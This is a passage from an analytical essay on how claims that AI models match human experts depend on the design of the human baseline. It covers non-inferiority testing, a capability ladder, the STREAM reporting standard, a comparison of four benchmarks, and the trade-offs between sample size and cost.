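Doria and colleagues avoid this trap with a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the agent. The researchers choose a margin, and an agent passes only if the data rule out that it is worse than the experts by more than that. Let

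$$D = \mu_{\text{agent}} - \mu_{\text{human}}$$

be the difference between the average scores. The margin is one point, so an agent passes if the lower 95% confidence bound on $D$ is above −1. Noisy results widen the confidence interval, which makes passing harder.

The two tasks were to understand a program with its own communication protocol, called RPC, and an encrypted file manager, called Secrets. Each had a rubric of seven points. Nine models tried each task five times. These are the scores of the people and of four of the models:

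| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, passed on both tasks. Doria and colleagues call the models' understanding "statistically human-competitive". This understates the result, because the models were compared with the top ten of 48 people. The three models took about 11 minutes per task, while the top ten people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

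The study also groups GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as "frontier" models and tests their combined average. That average shows how the meanings of "matches" come apart, even with the same data:

| Meaning of "matches" | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Above the average of all 48 people | Yes, 5.2 against 4.2 | Yes, 5.1 against 3.2 |
| No more than one point below the top ten | No, 1.5 behind and possibly 2.2 | Yes, 0.4 behind and at worst 0.9 |
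| No significant difference from the top ten | No | Yes |

The average of all 48 participants is a low bar because some were novices. On Secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.2, the same as the average participant and more than two points below the top ten. The models fail as a group on RPC only because of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the other two match the top participants. Saying that "frontier models" match the top participants, or that they don't, would be wrong about at least one of the three.

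One point is a generous margin. The top ten were 2.5 points ahead of the middle 28 on RPC and 2.2 ahead on Secrets, so an agent could fall 40–45% of the way from the top group to the middle one and still be within the margin. Doria and colleagues chose it because even strong analysts sometimes miss a point. The margin's size matters little for the three models that passed, which scored within 0.1 of the top people on RPC and above them on Secrets, but it matters a lot for the frontier group on Secrets, which barely passed.

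Ranking people by points per unit of time could have left slow, thorough analysts with high scores out of the top ten, but there were probably few of them. The middle 28 averaged 3.3 on Secrets with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a score of 6 would have been extraordinary among them. It is less clear whether some of the top ten had AI help, since the ranking covers all 48 people, who came from an earlier study of how people and language models work together.

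The grading adds some noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked the agents' answers and agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of the points checked. On a seven-point rubric, this means it marked about 0.4 points per answer wrongly on average, though errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Whether a model "matched" the experts also depended on how it received the code. Gemma 4, a Google model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to look up parts of the program with the kind of tools people used. When the researchers put the whole program, translated into readable code, into its instructions, it scored 6.8 and passed the test. It didn't pass on Secrets. If the researchers had tried only the first set-up, the model would have seemed far below the experts.

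That method works only if the program fits into the model's context window. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the type, were too large even for a million-token context window. The two tasks given to the 48 participants were both compact, though 39 participants had agreed that they were representative of real software. The study is strong evidence that three models can match very good analysts on small programs, but large programs would need a separate test.

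### One ladder from average human to top performer

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to give "expert level" a single meaning across benchmarks. It started from the Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks, a framework by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The framework uses models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. The Policy Lab then added groups of people to the framework as if they were models.

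| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers on two general tests, and a published human score on trivia |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | PhDs answering GPQA questions outside their field, annotators on school mathematics, one computer science PhD student on harder mathematics, and students using unfamiliar software |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | The two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond, and an estimate for a general knowledge test |
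| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | All the FrontierMath teams together, and a rate of agreement between finance experts |
| Top performer | 4.53 | A three-time mathematical olympiad gold medallist, and the top player on a benchmark called GeoBench |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same capability number as the domain experts. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, has a capability number of 2.81. The Policy Lab concludes that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will match top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

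The Policy Lab warns that most of its groups have only two to four scores, from studies with very different sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tools. In the table, for example, one of the three scores for domain experts is the benchmark creators' estimate, not a measurement. The finance figure for the committee is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not the share of tasks they got right. The top performers are two people, each tested on a different subject.

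A simplified version of the model shows how much a single score can matter. Suppose a group that gets a share $p$ of the answers right on a benchmark of difficulty $d$ has capability

$$c = d + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The two expert scores on GPQA Diamond, 81.2% and 69.7%, put "domain experts" at two points 0.63 apart, which is more than the 0.43 between a domain expert and a committee of them. The real framework fits many benchmarks at once, so its exact numbers would differ, but it can't make up for scores that nobody collected.

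Even the order of the groups depends on which benchmarks are included. The Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they test things that are easy for people and have been hard for AI models, such as common sense. With those included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This happens because "difficulty" here means difficulty for AI. Suppose a common-sense test has a difficulty of 3 because models do badly on it, and a science test has a difficulty of 1. In the simplified model, crowd workers who get 84% on the common-sense test have a capability of 4.66, while specialists who get 81% on the science test have 2.45. The specialists would presumably do well on the common-sense test too, but they never took it. When the Policy Lab filled such gaps with extrapolated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. Its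 explanation that the data are too sparse is therefore probably right, but ranking those experts above the average human then depends on scores that were never measured.

One reader objected that the claims can't be true, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab replied that its figures come from real experts who took these tests in limited time and did worse than the leading models. It had already warned that reaching "domain expert level" doesn't mean a model can replace experts at work. The reply is sound for accuracy on well-defined questions, which is what the levels measure. But the reader was mainly complaining about the names, and "domain expert" does suggest somebody working in a field rather than taking a test.

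The forecast is harder to defend. Its interval is only ten months wide, although the level it refers to depends on two people's scores. The forecast date may also be too late, at least for mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath more than a year before that date. The 40 people together scored 35% on the benchmark, but they had only four and a half hours, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

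## What a report should disclose about its human baseline

Readers could catch many of the problems in expert-level claims themselves if every report described its human baseline properly. Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for this purpose, which condenses their recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline. They based these recommendations on research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies what test scores can show. Their low opinion of current practice comes from applying the same checklist to 115 published baselines, and they released the data.

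*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites earlier work on several common faults in human baselines. Samples are often so small that the human score is mostly noise. Reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans. A test built for models may need a different interface for people, and researchers sometimes shorten the human version to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

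### What STREAM requires

STREAM applies to the safety reports that AI developers publish with new models. Advisers on it included 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report can earn minimum or full credit for each item.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many, and their qualifications; for experts, also their field and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
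| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available, such as internet access | What motivated people to do well, how long they actually took, and any problems during the test |

The developer's own report must include these details, even if someone else collected the baseline and described it elsewhere. If the same rule covered tests of AI research, a company quoting a RE-Bench score would have to state in its own report who the experts were. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, extending the standard to AI self-improvement would be fairly easy.

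The standard includes an invented example of a good description. Fifteen experts with PhDs, 13 of them based in the US, had eight hours and unrestricted internet access but no AI. They earned $200 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $200 for high scores, and 14 of them rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. They averaged 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. This takes about a paragraph, and it lets a reader see that a model scoring 70% hasn't clearly beaten the experts, because its score falls inside that interval.

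The minimum requirements are much weaker. PaperBench's human baseline would meet them, because a best-of-three score counts as a summary and only full credit requires reporting the uncertainty. Reporting pay is also optional, although METR blames its pay scheme for its contractors' surprisingly short time horizon of 1.5 hours. The minimum should include both, since they can change the result and are easy to report. Even full credit wouldn't mean the baseline is good, because the standard grades only the reporting.

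A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. It can argue that a baseline would be too expensive, illegal or dangerous, or that it would be uninformative because weaker models already score far above experts.

Other guidance is less demanding. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests and explicitly excludes "expert capability assessment", meaning tests of whether AI can do specialised work at a professional level. It says little more about human baselines than that they help in judging whether a score is strong or poor and should be statistically robust. It gives much more detailed advice on the model's side, covering the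 number of trials, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and the settings that evaluators tried and rejected.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to report how they chose their sample size and how small a difference their study could detect. Few reports of human baselines include either.

### Four benchmarks side by side

The table applies a short version of these checklists to the four main benchmarks. The entries for METR's HCAST tasks and for RE-Bench come mainly from Kwa and colleagues' paper on time horizons, so "not in the paper" in those entries refers to that paper. HCAST and RE-Bench each have their own paper, which may fill some of the gaps.

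| | METR (HCAST) | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not in the paper; about 460 attempts | Not in the paper; 61 according to Jiang and colleagues | Thousands of teams; number of people not reported | 8 |
| How recruited | Contractors; how METR found them is not in the paper | Same pool as HCAST | Nobody recruited; teams chose to enter | CV screen, then a technical test |
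| Pay | Bonuses for success and speed; amounts not in the paper | Same incentives as HCAST; amounts not in the paper | Prizes averaging $25,974 per contest | Not reported |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | 8 hours | Weeks or months; hours worked not reported | Part-time over four weeks, up to 48 tracked hours |
| Tools | Same environment as the agents; no AI | AI allowed; which tools is not in the paper | Competitors' own choice; not reported | One GPU; AI assistants allowed |
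| Attempts per task | About three successes on average | Not in the paper | One ranked result per team | 3 |
| Summary rule | Geometric mean of successful times | Average score of people who worked 7 to 9 hours | Medal cutoffs on the final leaderboard | Best of three, chosen after a week |
| Spread | One estimate for all tasks together | Not in the paper | Every team's score | Not reported |

Researchers documented their agents better than the people they compared them with, even when they tested both themselves. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues report the score of nearly every run by nine agent set-ups on all 20 papers. They also advise others to run each agent several times, because results on the same paper vary so much. People's results probably vary too, but the study gives only the best human attempts. Its acknowledgements name all eight participants, but it does not report how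 each of them scored. MLE-bench is the only one of the four to publish every human score, which was possible because Kaggle had already published them.

The other gap is pay. Kwa and colleagues describe METR's bonuses without giving amounts, and Starace and colleagues don't mention pay. METR's rate works out to roughly $60 an hour (over $150,000 for 2,529 hours), if the two figures cover the same work. That is about half the $119 that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for TasteVal's experts, and a reader can infer something from it about which professionals would have taken the job.

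### The cost of expert time

Good baselines are expensive (about $9,000 per human run in TasteVal), so a rule requiring large samples would probably lead many developers to skip human baselines.

Some improvements, however, require no new data. Starace and colleagues graded all twelve human attempts after a week to decide which ones to extend. Publishing those results would have shown how much the participants differed and let readers summarize the scores in whichever way suited their question.

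Small increases in sample size also help more than one might expect. For $n$ people whose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the margin of error on their average is

$$m = t_{n-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a standard multiplier, which is very large for tiny samples because they say little about how widely scores spread. The confidence interval in STREAM's example implies a standard deviation of about 19 points. With 20 points and TasteVal's costs, the margins are:

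| People on one task | 95% margin of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±50 points | $27,000 |
| 6 | ±21 points | $55,000 |
| 12 | ±13 points | $109,000 |
| 30 | ±7 points | $274,000 |

Going from three people to six cuts the margin of error by more than half for an extra $27,000. Adding 18 more people to a group of 12 costs six times as much and narrows the margin by only about six points. With three people, it is often impossible to tell where the average expert would score.

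Researchers who care about a whole benchmark more than any one task can also spread the same number of attempts over more tasks. Suppose an agent's lead over the average expert varies between tasks with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $k$ tasks and $n$ people on each, the standard error of the agent's average lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

ignoring any noise in the agent's own score. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 20, twelve attempts give a standard error of 11.5 points when three people do each of four tasks, 10.0 when two people do each of six, and 8.2 when one person does each of twelve. The last design is the most precise, but it can't show how much people differ on the same task. Two people on each of six tasks is a sensible compromise.

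A human baseline represents the whole benchmark only if the tasks people attempted are a fair sample of it. PaperBench's participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. That is reasonable when people are scarce, but their results are weak evidence of how people would do on the other 16 papers.

Describing a small sample well also takes little work. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests cognitive abilities of language models, compares them with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. It states that the test takes at most about five hours and that participants could use pen and paper, calculators and dictionary or translation software, but not search engines or AI. Everyone whose answers passed the quality checks got $70, or $2,520 for all 36.

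*AwarenessBench* reports exactly which people the model is compared with. It also discloses their pay, which lets readers see a weakness in the baseline. The fixed payment works out at about $14 an hour for someone who takes the full five hours, and it gives people little reason to do more than pass the checks.

### Too few qualified people

Money doesn't help if hardly anyone can do the task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a large sample of people with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, to capture the full range of human ability. That suits general reasoning tests, but there might be only a few dozen people in the world qualified to attempt a month-long problem in an obscure branch of machine learning, most of them busy.

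A baseline of two specialists can still be useful if the report says that there were two, how they were recruited, and how many others tried and gave up. The claim can then be about those two people instead of "experts". The number who gave up matters most on long tasks, where METR found that often fewer than half of attempts succeeded.

Publishing every score is harder when the baseline has only a few people, because readers might guess whose score is whose. PaperBench's participants, for example, may have been willing to be named in the study but reluctant to have a score of 3% published next to their names. Researchers can ask for consent beforehand and list scores without names, though with only two or three specialists even an anonymous list may identify someone. In that case, reporting the range is better than nothing.

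When nobody suitable is available for a baseline, experts can help set a reference score. STREAM gives a hypothetical example in which eight biosecurity experts agree, over three rounds, that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. A panel of engineers could similarly estimate what a competent colleague would score after a month. The report would need to label this as an estimate, since METR's estimates of task length were sometimes wrong by a factor of four or more.

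The easiest alternative to a human baseline is to compare a new model with an older one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that this can hide danger, because each model looks only slightly better than the last while capability keeps rising.

### Baselines that go out of date

*STREAM (ChemBio)* favours human baselines partly because they stay stable, while the best AI system's score changes every few months. Human baselines are stable if people work without AI, as on HCAST and *AwarenessBench*, but much less so on the other three benchmarks in the table.

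Developers may not be able to hire new experts every time a better coding assistant comes out, but they can check the old baseline with a small sample. Five experts working eight hours on each of two RE-Bench tasks would take 80 hours and cost about $9,500 at $119 an hour, roughly the price of one TasteVal run. If their scores were far above the 2024 average, readers would know to discount the old baseline. Five people per task would reveal only a large change, which is the kind that matters here.

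Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new Kaggle contests to MLE-bench so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. Each new contest's leaderboard would also provide a current human baseline at no extra cost. But the entrants would presumably have used AI, and nobody would know how much of the baseline was human work.

A report can at least give the year of its human baseline and the tools participants could use. Evaluators can stop collecting new baselines once models are far ahead of experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts this as a reason to leave them out.

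### Wording the claim

Many baselines will remain small, old or unrepresentative, and the cheapest remedy is to claim less. DeepCode's PaperBench result is a convenient test because the scores for the system and for the people are both public. A loose summary would be "DeepCode matches human experts at replicating AI research." A version that states the people, the conditions and the summary rule is longer, but still fits in a short paragraph:

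On three machine-learning papers, DeepCode scored an average of 75.9% for code over three runs, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. People who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 72.4% for code after 48 hours of part-time work. They could use AI assistants, and they could also earn marks for running the experiments. The human score is based on only the best of three attempts at each paper.
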